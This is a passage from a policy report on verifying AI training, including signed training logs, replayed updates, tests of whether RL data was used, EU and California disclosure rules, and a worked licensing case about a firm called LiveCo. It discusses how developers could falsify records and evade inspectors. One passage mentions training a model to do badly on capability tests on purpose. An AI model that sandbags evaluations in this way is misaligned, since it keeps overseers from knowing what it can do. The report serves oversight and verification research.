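Shavit adapted this check from a method for proving who trained a model. Other researchers have since found ways to fool the original method, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. One promising defence is to make the developer commit to all its training data before the run starts, when it can't know which weights the inspectors will later examine. But Shavit notes that it isn't obvious how to do this for online reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist yet. LiveCo could commit to each batch just before using it, but without other safeguards it could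 run the update in secret first and then decide what to commit to.

Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system, described in *Training Witnesses*, that writes this kind of record during training. Its purpose is to let researchers prove how they trained a model, but a regulator could use the same information. At every update, the software records fingerprints of the batch of data and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so a developer can't remove an update without breaking the chain. For a random sample of about 1% of updates, it also repeats the calculation to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change.

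To save time, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of perpendicular vectors and hashes the much smaller result instead of all the weights. Changing only a few weights almost certainly changes this fingerprint. A developer could try to design a change that leaves the fingerprint intact, but would have to spread the change across many weights, making it easier to detect in the replays. Liu and Sharma tried such an attack on a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint exposed every altered model they report.

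On a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest tested, the system made training take up to 1.19 times as long and use up to 1.11 times as much memory. Composer 2 is about 500 times larger than that model. When 1% of updates were replayed, the system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts large enough to poison a model.

Random replays are less effective against a small loop, because there are fewer optimiser steps to check. If the system replays 1% of steps, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one false record only after the developer has falsified about 300. Suppose LiveCo's five-hour cycle contains ten steps, or 48 a day. If LiveCo falsified all of them, the system would probably catch it within a week. If LiveCo falsified only one a day, reaching the same chance of detection would take about ten months. Replaying 10% of steps would cut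 the ten months to about one, and would use a manageable 18 or so chip-hours per cycle.

The signatures come from a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption may be acceptable for their public leaderboard of research models, but a state could put far more effort into breaking the program, so a treaty would need hardware that the inspectors control.

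### What the batches would reveal

A verifier can't tell reinforcement learning from imitation with a compute ledger, but often can with a training record, because each rollout in a reinforcement learning batch comes with a number that scales its effect on the update. If some of these numbers are negative, the developer is doing more than imitating. If LiveCo trained only on accepted sessions and weighted them equally, that would amount to imitation, but the verifier could still see that users' reactions had determined which sessions went into the batch.

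An inspector could also compare the batches with the traffic record. Liu and Sharma's system lets a verifier check whether a particular text was in the training data. The inspector could take the programmer's bug-fix session from LiveCo's stored traffic, confirm its hash, and search for it in the training record. A match would show that LiveCo trained on a live session. The two systems have different designers, so somebody would first have to make their records compatible.

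LiveCo could avoid a match by rewriting sessions before training on them. For example, it could use a model to condense them into general lessons, as in Online Experiential Learning. The inspector would then have to examine both the data and the program that prepared it.

### Secrets, privacy and storage

To re-run an update, an inspector needs the weights, the training code, the rewards and the customers' sessions, which are most of what a developer wants to protect. Shavit proposes doing this on a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer would initially hand over only hashes, and the cluster would later report whether the files passed the checks. Shavit concedes that such clusters may be hard to maintain. Cankaya's design doesn't need chips that both sides trust, and no confidential data would leave the monitored site, even in encrypted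 form.

Neither arrangement removes the need to keep customers' data. A session may contain private source code or passwords. If the programmer asks LiveCo to delete the session, LiveCo can keep the hash, but inspectors can no longer re-run the update that used the session. A law could delay deletion until after the inspection, but that would be bad for customers' privacy. It could instead accept some gaps in the record, but a dishonest developer could then create gaps on purpose and blame customers' deletion requests.

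Storage is expensive as well. A full checkpoint of a model the size of Composer 2 takes up 12.5 TB, at about 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimiser state. Saving one every five hours would add 60 TB a day, or 22,000 TB a year. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% of their training compute much more readily than 20%, and warns that very strict verification may make states less likely to comply.

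### Disclosure duties

The EU's AI Act already requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, using a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The provider must state whether it used data from "user interactions with the AI model" for training. If it did, it must describe the services that collected the data and say whether the data was text, images or something else. It must also state whether training continues on new data after the latest collection date listed.

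Cursor would seem to have to answer "yes" to both questions because of its loop. But the form has no question about how the model learned from its users, so a developer who trains on their data by imitation once a year would give the same answers. Its references to reinforcement learning appear under synthetic data and other human-generated data. The question about users also excludes customer data used to fine-tune models "for specific purposes". That might exempt versions of an agent trained for particular organisations, an option Cursor is exploring.

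The form reveals little about scale because providers only choose between less than 1 billion tokens of text, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. At 4.8 billion tokens a day, the worked example's live loop would take more than five years to reach 10 trillion on its own. Providers may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate. If further training makes the summary out of date, they have to update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

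A false answer could lead to a fine. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular content was in the training data.

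California also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a summary may name a data source and a collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. The AI company xAI has asked a federal appeals court to block enforcement against it while its case continues, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November 2026.

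### Reward signals and the people who handle them

Inspectors can also examine the software on the user's computer. Cursor's reward depends on code in the editor that reports what users do. An inspector could install the editor on a test machine, accept some edits, reject others and record what the software sends back. These reports alone wouldn't show that the company trains on user sessions, because companies also collect such information to find bugs or measure how popular a feature is. Finding no reports wouldn't rule out training either, since OpenClaw-RL can take its reward from the user's next message without changing the user's software.

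The developer's servers are a better place to look. An inspector could follow one accepted edit through the company's systems and see whether any program records it as a score for a stored session. Employees could help interpret what the inspector finds. For example, a column of numbers between −1 and 1 might contain rewards, or it might be used to filter out faulty code. If inspectors ask two engineers separately what the column is for, their answers should agree. Private interviews are probably most useful when inspectors have a specific question like this one.

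### Looking for traces in the model

If the records are missing or suspect, the verifier can look for evidence in the model itself. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a developer used a given prompt in reinforcement learning. Older tests look for signs that a model has memorised a particular text, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so there may be no fixed text to memorise.

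The test compares the model with its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. Both answer the same prompt several times, and the test measures how much more often the trained model succeeds and how much its word probabilities have changed. A statistical model, fitted to prompts already known to be in or out of the training data, combines these measurements into a score.

Liu and colleagues tried this on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on maths problems with two reinforcement learning methods. Given one prompt from the training set and one from outside it, the test scored the training prompt higher 71–84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unused prompts, it correctly flagged 7–15% of the training prompts.

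That is too weak to settle whether LiveCo trained on one programmer's session, but a verifier can test many sessions at once. At those rates, the test would flag 70 to 150 of 1,000 sessions that LiveCo had trained on, and about one of 1,000 that it hadn't. Sessions from customers who opted out of training could serve as a comparison group, if those sessions resemble the rest.

The rates would probably be much lower for a live loop. The models in the experiment went through their training prompts up to 60 times, and the test did little better than guessing early in training. A live loop may use each session only once. The test also performed close to chance on problems the model could already solve reliably. It needs a way to check whether an answer is correct, so Liu and colleagues say it doesn't directly extend to training on subjective preferences. The same limitation applies to rewards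 based on users' satisfaction.

The verifier would also need the earlier checkpoint and the probability of each word, which customers normally can't see. Hashes would prevent LiveCo from supplying a false earlier checkpoint.

Repeated capability tests need less access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor that can verify or restrict how the chips are used. One possible rule would require regular tests during training and stop the run if the model's score exceeded a limit. Inspectors could simply test each LiveCo checkpoint when the company submits its hash.

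Small improvements between consecutive checkpoints would be hard to detect. If an agent completes 60% of 1,000 test tasks, random variation gives its score a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Two independent scores would have to differ by about 4.4 points to be clearly distinguishable, so comparing checkpoints several months apart would be more useful than comparing consecutive ones. A higher score would still not show which data caused the improvement.

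A developer could also train its model to do badly on the tests. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult open problem". Inspectors could make such training harder by building the tests from real customers' tasks, which would contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

### Learning without new weights

An agent can learn from its users even if its weights never change. Suppose the coding agent discovers that the payment form's tests don't cover refunds. It writes a note, and the software adds the note to the prompt the next time somebody works on the form. The agent now does better work, but nobody has run a backward pass and the hash of the weights hasn't changed.

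For some purposes, this works about as well as training. Memory tools did so in experiments by Wang and colleagues when each user had a separate model. The users' preferences in those experiments were simple, so the result doesn't show that notes could turn a weak model into a strong agent. A developer can go further by sharing notes between customers, or by automatically trying out different prompts and keeping those users like best.

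*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that an agent's capability can depend as much on its scaffold as on its model. The compute thresholds it reviews, including the EU's, cover computation during training but not during use. In a compute ledger, a session in which an agent reads its notes looks like a slightly longer customer session. Reading 5,000 tokens of notes before a 50,000-token session adds about 10% to the compute for serving it, or less if the server has already processed the notes for someone else.

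Recomputing customers' answers would reveal the notes, because an answer that depends on a note can't be reproduced without it. LiveCo would have to include its notes with the files for each check. It could also submit hashes of its prompts and shared notes, as Cankaya suggests for scaffolds. Hashing each customer's private notes would be less informative, since those notes might change after every session.

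Inspectors could measure the effect by testing the agent with and without its notes. Notes are also easier to undo than training, because the developer can read and delete them. A rule could therefore be more lenient about notes than about new weights, but it would have to mention notes.

### A licence to sell a coding tool

Suppose a regulator lets LiveCo sell an approved coding agent and a separate model that completes code. LiveCo may keep training the completion model to imitate public code. It may not use reinforcement learning on customers' sessions, and it may change the agent's weights only to compress them. The verifier asks for five records.

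| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Dated hashes of all served weights, prompts and shared notes | When LiveCo changed either product, and which part it changed |
| Randomly chosen requests and answers, for recomputation | Whether customers receive the declared versions |
| Training log with every batch and the number applied to each example | What each update used, and whether it went beyond imitation |
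| A map of where user signals go after they leave the editor | Whether acceptances and complaints become rewards |
| Test scores for each version of the agent, with notes on and off | Whether the agent is improving, and whether notes are responsible |

The completion model's hash changes every day, as the licence allows. The verifier replays a sample of its updates and finds only public code and no negative numbers in the batches. In April, the agent's hash changes. LiveCo says it compressed the weights, but when inspectors compress the approved version in the same way, they get a different file.

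The inspectors ask for the training log, and LiveCo replies that none exists because it did no training. Using the map of user signals, they find a table that pairs sessions with scores, which two engineers separately describe as rewards. This is strong evidence that LiveCo broke the licence, even though the inspectors can't re-run the missing updates. If the table had been used only to find bugs, they would still have an unexplained change to the weights, but much less evidence of its cause.

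Suppose instead that the agent's hash never changes and every recomputed answer matches. Over six months, its score on 1,000 test tasks rises from 52% to 60% with notes on, but stays at 52% with notes off. The agent has learned from its users without LiveCo breaching its licence, which restricts only reinforcement learning and changes to the weights.
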